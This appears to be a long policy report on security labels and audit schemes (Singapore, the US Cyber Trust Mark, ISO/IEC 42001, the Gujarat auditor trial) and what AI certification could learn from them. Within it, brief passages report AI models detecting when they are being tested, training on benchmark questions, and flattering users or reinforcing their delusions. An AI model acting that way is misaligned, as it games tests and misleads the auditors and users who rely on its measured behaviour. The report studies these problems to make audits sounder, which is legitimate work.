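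The scheme is voluntary except for home routers, which must meet Level 1 to be sold in Singapore. The government plans to raise this minimum to Level 2 by the end of 2027. MDDI says that Level 1 no longer gives enough protection against attacks on encryption, logins and stored data. Some makers had already exceeded the minimum. ASUS, for example, obtained Level 2 labels for two gaming routers in February 2026, shortly before MDDI announced the change.

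Singapore recognises some foreign security labels and certificates, which can save manufacturers a second assessment. A German security label counts as Level 2 in Singapore, and the basic South Korean certificate counts as Level 3, according to CSA's *CLS(IoT) for Manufacturers*. Manufacturers can also apply for Singapore's Level 3 or 4 and the Finnish label together. An agreement with Japan took effect on 1 June 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Singapore and Japan launch mutual recognition of IoT cybersecurity labels*. Recognition makes a label more useful to manufacturers because one assessment counts in several markets. It could also lead them to apply through whichever country has the easiest procedure, so CSA tries to align the requirements first.

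### Have makers changed their devices?

A member of CSA's staff told Cybersecurity Magazine that the agency judges the scheme's effects by tracking the number of labelled products, whether products move to higher levels, how many consumers know the label, and how many devices in Singapore are infected. The number of labelled products and consumer awareness measure the label's popularity. A move to a higher level could mean that a maker improved its device, or that it paid for a laboratory test that the old device would have passed.

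Infection counts measure security more directly. An international operation against a botnet, a network of devices hijacked by criminals, found about 2,700 infected devices in Singapore, including routers. CSA hopes the number will fall as labelled products become more common. But a national total, like a raw count of AI incidents, is not a rate. To compare infection rates, CSA would need to know which infected devices had a label and how many labelled and unlabelled devices were in use.

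CSA probably already holds better evidence. At Level 3, a maker must repair the real errors that the laboratory's code scan finds, and the laboratory then tests the software again. The laboratory must describe the errors and repairs in its report to CSA. Totals from these reports would show how many errors makers fixed during certification. TRUSTe withheld this information when it defended its privacy seal. Some makers would have found the errors later anyway, so the totals would be an upper limit on what certification achieved through these repairs.

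Outsiders cannot easily tell from makers' own documents whether labels got rid of weak default passwords. *Easier Said Than Done* (2023), a study of security advice for connected devices, searched makers' published material for information about default passwords and found none for 30 devices. Six makers mentioned a default password, but two of these were parental-control PINs that gave no protection against online attacks. To find out, researchers would have to buy devices and test them.

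Labels might also lead makers to support devices for longer. *Security Update Labels* (2019) proposed printing on each product how long its maker will supply security updates, and argued that this could motivate makers to invest more in updates. This prediction about competition is plausible, because buyers can compare five years of updates with two without knowing anything about security, but it is not evidence of what makers did.

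Researchers could measure the effect of Singapore's coming rule by testing a sample of routers both now and after Level 2 becomes compulsory. They could do the same with cameras, which face no such requirement. If routers improved more than cameras, the rule would probably be the reason. Researchers should start soon, because makers that know the deadline will improve their routers before it arrives.

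### Voluntary labels and compulsory rules

The UK decided not to rely on voluntary action to secure devices. A government report, summarised in *Ask the Experts* (2020), argued that companies lacked incentives to follow good security practice. It recommended banning default passwords and requiring security updates and a way for outsiders to report flaws. The UK later passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act, and Singapore accepts compliance with the Act as equivalent to Level 1 of its cybersecurity label.

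A maker can earn one asterisk on Singapore's cybersecurity label for doing what the law already requires in Britain. The British law binds careless makers too, but it gives no maker a reason to do more than the minimum, whereas Singapore's higher levels might. For routers, Singapore combines the two approaches by setting a legal minimum for all makers and awarding extra asterisks to those that go beyond it.

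The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, will impose security requirements on connected products. Its main requirements do not apply yet, so their effect on products is still unknown.

### The US Cyber Trust Mark

The United States chose a voluntary label, the Cyber Trust Mark, but has struggled to launch it. The Biden administration announced the mark in July 2023. Under the Federal Communications Commission's *Cybersecurity Labeling for Internet of Things* (2024), qualifying devices will carry the mark and a QR code that links to a public registry with more detail. Private administrators will handle applications, and a lead administrator will recommend the standards and tests.

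The Cyber Trust Mark's first lead administrator, the testing company UL Solutions, stepped down in December 2025 before any product was labelled. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Looking for New Cyber Trust Mark Administrator* (2026) reports that the FCC had paused the programme that June over UL's testing sites in China and its joint venture with a Chinese firm. In April 2026 the FCC chose a replacement, ioXt Alliance, an American non-profit that certifies connected devices. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance* (2026) lists its duties.

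FCC Commissioner Olivia Trusty, who now leads the rollout, wants labels on products in 2027. The law firm Wiley notes in *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program* that the FCC still has to settle the required security controls, the tests and the registry. The FCC is also taking comments until 23 December 2026 on how to deal with complaints, counterfeit labels and products that stop meeting the requirements.

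A committee of stakeholders recommended that makers renew the Cyber Trust Mark every five years, to limit the burden on them. The FCC bureau in charge prefers every three years because threats change quickly, according to *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026). The bureau may also order more frequent checks for baby monitors, home security cameras and products for children, where a break-in could do more harm.

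The mark may not be worth much to makers at first. The FCC has suggested that the mark will help products sell, but declined to protect holders from lawsuits. Wiley warns in an alert that a maker has to weigh the sales advantage against the risk of making a public statement about its product's security, which a customer could cite in a lawsuit after a breach. A careful maker might decide not to apply, even if its product would pass.

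### What AI marks could copy

Unlike most AI marks, Cyber Essentials is clear about what it is meant to prevent. An AI scheme could begin with a similarly narrow aim, such as preventing chatbots from revealing customers' data, and choose a few safeguards to achieve it. The vulnerability studies also suggest an inexpensive test to run before launch. Researchers could take 200 recorded AI incidents and judge how many each proposed criterion would have prevented. A criterion that would have prevented almost none might still be worth including, but the scheme's designers would have to explain why.

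That test would be harder to run for AI than it was for cybersecurity. Experts broadly agree on what a software flaw is and whether an update fixes it, but they often disagree about whether an AI system is unfair. News reports of AI incidents also rarely give enough technical detail to show what would have prevented them. The test would work better for security and privacy failures than for subtle bias.

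AI certification schemes could also adopt levels like Singapore's, but the label should include a written statement of whether anyone tested the product. Shoppers cannot tell from Singapore's asterisks that Level 2 relies on documents and Level 3 on laboratory tests. Small developers could start with a declaration, and buyers with more at stake could insist on a tested level. Assessors at that level could record each fault and repair, as Singapore's laboratories do, and the certification body could publish the totals every year.

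Including liability cover with the certificate is another idea worth borrowing. If the insurer providing this cover sold the same policy to uncertified developers, it could compare the two groups' claims once the mark had thousands of holders. The insurer should also ask every new customer, certified or not, which safeguards it already has, so that a later study could separate the mark's effect from what developers were already doing.

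## How do developers get a mark without changing what they do?

A developer can have only its safest product certified, write policies that its staff ignore, look for a lenient auditor or build a system to pass one particular test. Nobody seems to have measured how often AI developers do any of this, and the best-documented cases come from older fields such as health software. There is strong evidence, though, that auditors' independence matters. In a randomised trial in India, auditors reported far more honestly once factories no longer chose and paid them, and the factories then polluted less.

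### Leaving out the risky product

A company that applies for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate proposes which part of its business the certificate will cover. This can be a single department, according to AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*. *Customer Guidance and Gap Analysis* (2025), from the British certification body ISOQAR, gives applicants two sample scope statements. One covers a single hosted platform that checks and reports sales and marketing data, and only its use by certain managers in the sales and marketing teams.

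The certification body must confirm that a developer's risk assessment reflects its activities, but only those within the scope of the certification. If a company sells a meeting scheduler and a system that screens job applicants, but submits only the scheduler for certification, the auditor has no reason to ask whether the screening system is biased.

Large AI companies also have only some of their products certified. Microsoft lists Microsoft 365 Copilot and its chat version as covered, and separately announced certification for Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot. The list has since grown to eight products, according to the Polish technology site CentrumXP's *Microsoft 365 Copilot przeszedł kluczowy audyt bezpieczeństwa z doskonałym wynikiem*.

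None of this shows that a company left out a product because it was risky. Microsoft's additions include a tool for radiologists, which could do more harm than an office assistant. Companies may start with the products whose customers ask for a certificate. But outsiders can't easily tell a gradual start from a deliberate omission, because a list of certified products doesn't include the reasons others are missing.

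A certificate may also cover only part of what a customer cares about. Hikvision, a Chinese maker of surveillance cameras, holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its head office, and its UK arm promotes the standard to customers. Professional Security explains that the standard concerns processes at headquarters, not local sales and marketing subsidiaries. A shop that buys cameras for face recognition still has to judge whether it is using them fairly.

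The simplest remedy is to publish the scope wherever the certificate appears. BSI's public directory, *Check company, site and product certificates*, does this for an information security certificate that lists a Hikvision site, naming smart meters among the hardware covered. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) names no products. OpenAI's compliance table is more helpful for three other standards, showing, for example, that two of the company's eight enterprise products fall under only two of the three.

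Certification bodies could go further by requiring applicants to list all their AI systems and naming on the certificate any high-risk ones it doesn't cover. A company could still certify only its scheduler, but its customers would know to ask about the screening system.

### Paperwork without practice

Developers can most easily get a mark without changing what they do when an auditor reads their policies but doesn't check whether anyone follows them. The allegations against Delve, an American start-up that sells software for preparing security audits, go further. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, accused the company of faking evidence, writing auditors' conclusions for them and skipping major requirements while telling clients they were fully compliant. DeepDelver is the pseudonym of a former client, according to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2026), which also reported that the start-up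 accelerator Y Combinator had dropped Delve.

Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that several clients, including Wispr Flow and Lovable, announced they were moving to rival platforms. Delve denies the accusations. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), Delve says that it does not issue compliance reports and that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions. Delve also says the supposedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates. The press coverage confirms the dispute and Delve's loss of support, but it does not prove that the compliance reports were fake.

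The accusations concern SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001, not AI certificates. But an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor also has to judge a company's processes largely from its records, so the same kind of fraud would be possible. Delve's explanation is plausible for some of the similarities, since two companies can describe the same safeguard in the same words. Identical test results or meeting minutes at two companies would be harder to explain.

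Auditors can make it harder to get by with faked paperwork by choosing the evidence themselves. An auditor could pick five model releases from the past year, ask for the original bias test results and check that they predate each release, rather than ask for the policy on bias testing. The auditor could then ask the engineers what they changed because of the results. Accreditors could also compare an auditor's reports on different clients and investigate any copied findings.

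### Choosing a lenient auditor

Developers who pay for their own audits have a reason to look for an auditor who will pass them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happens when companies can no longer choose an auditor this way. They worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, where highly polluting factories have had to submit yearly audits since 1996. The auditors visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the factory and the regulator.

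The old system already had safeguards. Audit team members needed technical degrees, and the regulator recertified each team every two years. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Yet factories said they paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 rupees ($800) at a textile plant, the most common type in the trial. At the lower price, many auditors probably skipped some of the required measurements.

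The trial covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly selected 233 for a new system, while the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of an audit and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, chosen at random. Half of these visits took place within ten days of the audit.

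In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed the same.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked some factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors there had reported that 93% of factories met the limit for airborne particles, and had put 73% in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found that 59% were over the limit. The table shows the results for all pollutants together, calculated from the published estimates:

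| Share of pollution readings | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Within the legal limit, according to rechecks | 56% | 62% |
| Falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. More honest auditors joining the system cannot fully explain the drop, because the 15 audit firms that worked under both systems at once in the second year reported more violations at the factories they had not chosen to work for.

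Factories responded to the stricter audits by polluting less. About six months after the last audit visits, their pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other factories. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the fall in air pollution was smaller and not statistically significant.

Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for large violations. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings to limit the influence of a few very dirty factories under the old system, the estimated reduction fell by about half. But they had good reason to think those readings were genuine, since the factories had long records of violations.

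The trial combined random assignment, central payment and rechecks, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Linking pay to accuracy probably helped, because auditors' pollution readings at the factories under the new system rose sharply just as the bonuses began. Limiting how long an auditor may serve a client was not enough by itself, since the old system already had such a limit.

### What Gujarat means for AI audits

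AI developers usually choose and pay their auditors, as Gujarat's factories did under the old system. Assuming auditors never failed a reading within the limit, a reading over the limit had about a 65% chance of passing under the old system and a 14% chance under the new one. In the earlier example, spending €200,000 on real change was worthwhile for the developer only if the chance of passing without it was below 55%. That developer would be better off changing nothing if AI audits were as weak as Gujarat's old system, but better off making the change if they were as strict as the new one.

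An AI scheme could copy Gujarat's new system. Applicants would pay a fixed fee into a common fund, the accreditor would pick a qualified auditor at random, excluding any with a conflict of interest, and a second team would repeat some of the checks. Auditors would then lose nothing by failing an applicant. The fee would probably have to rise, as it did in Gujarat, where the new rate was nearly double what factories had been paying.

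Developers could also refuse to take part, because AI marks are voluntary. Gujarat's factories were legally required to submit audits, and the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten in the year before the trial. Even so, roughly 30% submitted no audit in a given year. An AI developer that disliked its assigned auditor could choose a different mark, so random assignment would work best if it applied to every certification body for the same standard, or if large buyers insisted on it.

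Pollution is also easier to recheck than good management. Two engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar readings, but two competent auditors could disagree about whether a company's assessment of its AI risks is adequate. Rechecks would suit product certificates best, because a second team could give a hiring system the same test applications and compare the error rates. For a management-system certificate, the team could recheck facts, such as whether a safety review took place before a model's release.

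A less drastic option would be to let developers choose their auditors but make them disclose earlier applications and refusals, as US organic farmers must. But this would do little about an auditor already known to be lenient, because a developer could apply to that auditor first and have no refusals to disclose.

### Unaccredited auditors and the certifiers' reply

A developer can also hire an auditor that no accreditor has checked. In an announcement on ITWeb, BSI warned of a "wild west" of unaccredited providers of AI audits, though it had just gained its own accreditation and stood to benefit from the warning. Inc. reports that Delve is accused of outsourcing certifications to unaccredited firms overseas, and DeepDelver alleges that auditors advertised as American were "certification mills" in India.

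Buyers can protect themselves by checking who issued a certificate and who accredited the issuer. AWS's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, for example, names its certification body, Schellman, and Schellman's accreditor, the ANSI National Accreditation Board. Buyers should also check that the accreditation covers the AI standard, because a body accredited for information security may not be accredited for AI. If contracts accepted only accredited certificates, developers would have little commercial reason to use an unaccredited body.

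Certifiers say that accreditation and their own independence already keep audits honest. BSI says its accreditation confirms that it meets the highest international standards of impartiality, competence and consistency. *ISO 42001 Explained*, from another certification body, DQS, stresses that DQS does not design or run the systems it certifies, and says this independence gives its certificates their value. Accredited bodies also have a detailed standard to follow, ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for AI audits to the general rules for certification bodies, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025).

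Concern for their reputation should also discourage auditors from doing sham AI audits. BSI has more than 77,500 clients, so a scandal over one such audit could cost it far more than it earned from that client. Gujarat's audit firms probably had less to lose, and the regulator rarely examined their reports closely because it did not trust them. So it would be wrong to assume that 29% of the findings in ISO/IEC 42001 audits are false.

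That reply does not settle the matter, because Gujarat's auditors had official approval and could lose it for misreporting, yet false reports were common. DQS depends on its clients for income, even if it is independent of their AI systems. Duflo and colleagues point out that a reputation for leniency can attract business when companies choose their auditors.

Large, well-known firms face the same temptation. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia, who compared two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Credit rating agencies depend heavily on their reputation, but concern for it was apparently not enough to remove the conflict of interest.

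Accreditors could test accredited certifiers' claim to be reliable by repeating a random sample of their AI audits and publishing how often the results differed. If the claim is true, the rechecks would find few differences and give buyers a better reason to trust the certifiers.

### Building to the test

An honest auditor can still pass a bad product if the developer knows exactly what the test contains. The US government offered healthcare providers payments for using certified electronic health records, so software companies had a strong reason to get certified. A company had to attest that its product met the criteria and pass a test run by an accredited, independent body.

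One criterion required software to be able to retrieve any standardised drug code from a complete database. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million*, prosecutors alleged that eClinicalWorks, one of the country's largest vendors, typed the 16 codes needed for the test directly into its program. The software passed, although it lacked the ability that the test was meant to check.

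Prosecutors also alleged that the software kept inaccurate logs of user activity and sometimes failed to check reliably for drug interactions. In 2017 eClinicalWorks, along with three of its founders and three other employees, agreed to pay a total of $155 million to settle the allegations. No court found the company liable.

Ropes & Gray's *DOJ Announces Novel FCA Settlement with Leading Electronic Health Record Provider eClinicalWorks* (2017) notes that the software passed under controlled conditions but allegedly did not meet all the criteria in real use. The law firm calls some of the government's complaints arguably "hyper-technical". That may be fair for some of them, but a missed drug interaction could injure a patient.

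The certification body could have prevented the alleged trick by drawing new codes at random from the full database for each test. A vendor that had typed in 90% of the codes would then have had about a 19% chance of getting all 16 right (0.9¹⁶), and one that had typed in just 16 would have had almost no chance.

The settlement also required an outside organisation to assess the company's software quality controls for five years and report every six months. During that time, the company had to tell customers promptly about safety problems, and customers could get updated software free or have their data moved to a competitor without penalty. The transfer option made it easier for dissatisfied customers to leave, which a failed retest would not have done.

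AI developers can raise a model's score on a public benchmark by training it on the questions, so assessors need questions that the developer has not seen. Recent models can also detect when someone is testing them, as Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out, which weakens audits that rely on test behaviour. Assessors should therefore also examine a random sample of what the system did for real users, with personal details removed where possible.

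Certification bodies should also listen to people who use the product. A software technician who had worked for New York City brought the lawsuit against eClinicalWorks and received about $30 million of the settlement. The decisive reports in the organic grain fraud also came from outside the certification system, in that case from rival sellers. An AI certification body could set up a confidential channel for employees and customers and pay rewards for reports that expose a false certificate.

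### Displaying a mark that nobody awarded

The easiest way is to claim a mark without earning it, or to keep displaying one that has lapsed. A company may also claim to be covered by another company's certificate. For example, a start-up that builds its product on AWS might advertise the product as certified because AWS is. AWS tells customers that they are not "automatically certified by association", although using its certified services may make their own certification easier.

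A mark can also be real but misleading, like Randy Constant's organic certificates or the TRUSTe seals on websites that had missed their annual reviews.

A certification body could deal with lapsed marks by hosting the seal on its own website, so that the seal disappears from the holder's pages when the certificate ends. Clicking the seal would open an entry showing the certified product and the expiry date. A fraudster could still copy the image, but the copy would have no matching entry. This works less well for printed packaging, where buyers would have to scan a code or look up a certificate number.

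Companies that make false claims to the US government also risk large payments under the False Claims Act, the law used against eClinicalWorks. Policy Authority's *Cyber Settlements Put Audit Trails Under Scrutiny* reports that Johnson Controls and two subsidiaries agreed to pay $5 million over allegations that they had failed to meet cybersecurity requirements in federal contracts. The contracts ran from January 2018 to August 2025, so the threat of a lawsuit does not replace checking a supplier's certificate before signing.

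## What is a certificate worth after the model is updated?

A product certificate applies to the version that assessors examined, so it becomes a poorer guide to the current system with each update. Developers may update an AI system every few weeks, while its certificate can last for years. A management-system certificate can stay accurate through these updates because it covers the developer's management processes rather than the model.

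### What can change

Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, imagines a retailer that buys an AI system that has passed an assessment for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer might later retrain it on the past year's applications, which could slightly alter how well it ranks people from different groups. The vendor might replace the general-purpose model inside it, which may come from another company, with a newer one. The personnel department might lower the score needed for the shortlist, which takes no new code or data, or start using the system to choose employees for promotion.

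Developers can also rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives with every request), connect new tools or reset the filters that block harmful answers. The setup around a model can greatly affect how it behaves. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 long conversations in which another AI model played a user drawn to delusions, conspiracy theories or pseudoscience. They tested ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 both on the website and through OpenAI's programming interface, and assumed from OpenAI's documentation that the underlying models were the same in both places. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, through the programming interface as on the website. It referred users to outside help 40 times as often on the website. An assessor who tested it in only one of these settings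 would have learned little about how it behaved in the other.

A certificate can even become outdated because another vendor's product changed. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one system to estimate each patient's risk before surgery. An alarm system from a different vendor uses that estimate to set how closely it monitors the patient on the ward. If the first vendor recalibrates its system, the alarm system may work less well, although it has not changed.

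### Measured shifts in behaviour

Kirgis and colleagues also tested ChatGPT-5 through the programming interface twice, two months apart, under the same model name. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour had reversed by the second test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out that OpenAI can update the model behind this name without changing the name. A certificate that identified the system only by name would have covered it in both tests.

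Naming a dated model version in a certificate should prevent later updates from changing the certified model, but one case casts some doubt on that. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes a test in which a dated version of GPT-4o evaluated other AI agents. The main measure averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper concludes that OpenAI must have updated the model silently. That is possible, but eight zeros could also mean that something in the test had stopped working.

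Small changes are even harder to interpret, because a language model can answer the same question differently without any update. In a small manual test reported in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function passed every check with Claude Sonnet 4 one day and failed a security check the next. The paper suggests a silent change to the infrastructure as the likely cause, but one failure could be chance. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites an older comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in which the same version gave inconsistent answers 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another. A tester therefore has to measure this background variation before attributing a difference to an update.

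Newer versions are not always safer. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, gave the same 726 prompts, all written to provoke harmful answers, to two generations of models from four developers. The newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic gave harmful answers more often than their predecessors, while those from Mistral and Alibaba did so less often. The newer OpenAI and Anthropic models refused fewer requests, which probably explains part of their result. The developers presented these as new models, so a careful buyer would have known to ask whether an old certificate still applied.

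### Twenty-six versions and three audits

Suppose a developer updates its system every six weeks. Over a three-year certificate, customers will use 26 versions (156 weeks divided by six). An auditor who visits at the start and then after one and two years could examine only versions 1, 9 and 18. If one version had a serious fault that the next update removed, and the fault was equally likely to be in any of them, the auditor would have about a 12% chance of examining the faulty version.

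The problem is worse with longer certificates. An EU certificate for a system on the AI Act's list of sensitive uses can last up to four years, and at the same pace a developer would release 35 versions in that time. Even the 24-month Austrian seal would cover 18 versions, though its holders must check their own systems at set intervals.

The audit of a management system has an advantage here because the auditor can check records of versions that are no longer in use. By the first surveillance audit, the company would have made eight updates. Suppose it skipped its own safety tests for two of them. An auditor who chose three of the eight at random and asked for the test results would have a 64% chance of finding at least one gap and a 36% chance of missing both.

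But such an audit only shows whether the company followed its procedure. A developer could test all 26 versions, record that the last ten had become less fair, and release them anyway if its own objectives allowed it. The audits also have to take place, and TRUSTe failed to conduct many of its annual reviews.

### The rules for checking again

Certificates for ISO management-system standards usually last three years. The certification body carries out a full audit first, a surveillance audit in each of the next two years, and another full audit before renewing the certificate. These audits are scheduled by date, so a company that replaces its main model the day after one may not be audited again for a year.

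Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Schnurr explains that a change counts as one if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment, and if it either affects whether the system meets the act's requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. If a system keeps learning after its release, changes that the provider described in the original assessment are not substantial modifications.

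According to Schnurr, the retailer's plan to use its screening system for promotions would probably be a substantial modification. Routine retraining and a new underlying model are harder to classify, and Schnurr wants the EU's AI Office to publish lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial. Anyone who makes a substantial modification takes on the provider's duties, so a customer who makes one could become responsible for a new assessment. The act does not seem to require that customer to tell the original provider.

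The European Commission's *Article 44* also limits certificates to four years for the listed sensitive uses and five for AI in regulated products. The outside assessor can suspend or withdraw a certificate earlier if the system no longer meets the requirements. But most of the listed systems need only self-assessment, so they have no outside certificate to expire. None of these duties has begun, so nobody knows how providers will interpret them.

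In the United States, the FDA approves some updates to medical devices in advance. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell a device (FDA, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, 2025). The plan describes the intended changes and how the manufacturer will make them and monitor the results (*Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle*, 2024). If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can, for example, retrain the device on more data without applying again. Other changes can still require a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

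The three sets of rules compare as follows:

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EU AI Act (high-risk) | FDA change control plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the assessment | The company's processes | The system | The device and its planned updates |
| What leads to a new assessment | The calendar | A substantial modification, or the end of a certificate | A significant change outside the plan |
| Updates allowed without one | Any that follow the company's process | Those that don't affect compliance or purpose, and those planned in the assessment | Those in the plan |

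In all three, the company is the first to know about an update and usually decides which category it belongs in. Aviation puts more of the burden on the applicant. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) describes DO-330, a standard for software tools used in making aircraft systems, under which a change invalidates a tool's approval unless the applicant can show that it does not affect the grounds for approval. The paper argues that AI governance documents should work the same way. It also claims that none currently states when it becomes out of date, which is too sweeping if it includes laws, because the AI Act has a test for substantial modifications and Connecticut's pilot requires verifiers to have a procedure for reassessing models after material changes. But an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate carries only an expiry date, which is unrelated to updates.

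### Do updates stay within the plan?

Approving updates in advance makes sense only if an update changes what the developer said it would change. Usama and Qadir (2026) tested this in *Where Did the Update Go?* with language models of various sizes. Before training each update, they declared which questions it was supposed to affect, such as medical ones. They then gave the old and new versions the same questions, mainly multiple-choice ones from a pool of 34,136 in eleven subject areas, and counted the answers that changed.

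When an update was meant to adapt the model to one subject or introduce one policy, only about 7% to 36% of the changed answers were within the declared area. This can happen even when the update changes a larger share of answers inside that area than outside it. Suppose 10% of questions are medical, and an update intended for medicine changes the answers to 30% of those and 10% of the rest. The changed medical answers make up 3% of all answers and the changed non-medical answers make up 9%, so three-quarters of the changes are outside medicine.

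An ordinary accuracy test could miss this. After the medical and legal updates to the two main models, accuracy outside the declared area changed by at most 1.3 percentage points, even though between 7% and 13% of the answers there had switched between right and wrong. Most of the gains and losses cancelled out, but a customer who relied on a newly wrong answer would still be worse off.

Usama and Qadir also found that they could reduce unwanted changes by having the model keep reproducing the old version's answers to other questions while they trained an update. For updates that adapted a model to one subject, this cut unwanted changes to between a third and a seventh of their previous level. The method preserved large intended improvements, but one of the two models lost part of a small gain in medicine.

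With this method, a tester could confirm that an update had changed no more than 5% of answers outside the declared area, using a few hundred to a few thousand questions. The tester doesn't need to know the right answers, because the test only compares two versions. If an update had changed more than 5% of answers, there would be less than a 5% chance of finding no changes in a random sample of 59 questions. Real updates change a few answers, so a real test needs more questions.

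Developers could pass the test by declaring that an update might affect everything, so they have to publish the size of the area they declare. The test also failed for open-ended chat, where no update passed. Processing the same requests in different batches changed the substance of 11% to 21% of replies, even though the model was unchanged. A certification body could therefore use the test for a system that sorts job applications or medical images into categories, but not yet for a general chatbot.

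### Continuous certification and live registers

A certification body could collect monitoring data continuously and suspend a mark when the data cross an agreed limit, instead of waiting for the next audit. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes certificates that an authority could suspend after a serious incident, a change beyond the approved scope or the discovery that the evidence was wrong. Regulators, insurers and operators would see the suspension in the same public log.

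Not every test has to be run every day. *R-BED* (2026) proposes combining constant monitoring with reviews on fixed dates, scheduled retests of the safeguards, and a reassessment after certain events. The paper presents the benefit of dividing up the monitoring this way as a hypothesis.

The data could include the share of requests that two successive versions handle differently, a simple measure from *RADE* (2026). For instance, one version might answer a request that the other refuses or passes to a human. A change is not necessarily a fault, but assessors can use the measure to find requests to inspect. It misses cases where both versions answer and only the newer answer is wrong, so assessors would also need to check the answers.

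The limit for suspending a mark needs to account for the way false alarms accumulate over repeated updates. If a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each update, a developer that makes 25 harmless updates has a 72% chance of at least one. To keep the overall chance at about 5%, the certifying body would need a test with a 0.2% chance of a false alarm at each update, or a second test before any suspension. A limit below the model's background variation would raise alarms even without an update.

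Customers would need a quick way to see whether a mark was still valid. A code on the label could link to a live register showing the current version, the last version assessed and any suspension. The amended AI Act, as marked up in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets providers of digital systems make the CE marking available through a machine-readable code, but its article on the marking does not require a live record of updates. The planned US Cyber Trust Mark would use both a code and a register.

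Such a register could also help the system's users. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) point out that an update can be legal and still mislead users. For example, a doctor may have learned over months when to trust a diagnostic tool, but that experience may no longer apply once the tool is retrained. Telling doctors about every update would overwhelm them, so Ferrario and Hatherley suggest alerting each group of users only when a change affects how that group should rely on the system.

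Nobody seems to have published a trial of continuous certification for an AI mark, or figures for its cost. If the old and new versions each answered 2,000 questions at each of 25 updates over three years, the 100,000 answers would cost €1,000 in computing, at one cent each. An expert who spent two days on each update, at €1,000 a day, would add €50,000. Large developers could easily afford this, but small ones might not be able to unless they updated less often.

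Developers would also supply most of the monitoring data, and some might leave out bad results. The certification body could guard against this by sending its own test requests disguised as ordinary ones, much as engineers in the Gujarat trial repeated some of the auditors' pollution readings.

### When checking again delays a safety fix

Strict rules on updates can make a certified system less safe. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice ten times a week, and its developer has a fix that would prevent nine of these cases. If the certification body takes eight weeks to approve the fix, waiting for approval leads to 72 more cases of dangerous advice. The developer could release the fix at once and lose the mark until it is approved, but an uncertified competitor would not face that choice. A developer might also save up small fixes for one large release, which would make it harder to work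 out which change had caused a new problem.

Schnurr warns that a broad reading of "substantial modification" would discourage companies from improving their systems, and recommends generally exempting routine updates. Companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series that includes the paper. They could benefit from lighter rules, although CERRE states that they bear no responsibility for the content. The argument is still reasonable, and EU product rules already reduce the burden somewhat. Under official guidance, a manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects of a product that a substantial modification did not affect.

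However, given Usama and Qadir's results, it is hard to predict which aspects an update will affect. Small updates can also add up. If each of 25 updates changed a random 2% of a system's decisions, about 40% of its decisions would have changed at least once, even though no single update looked important. Schnurr suggests periodically reviewing whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial modification, but notes that this would add to companies' costs.

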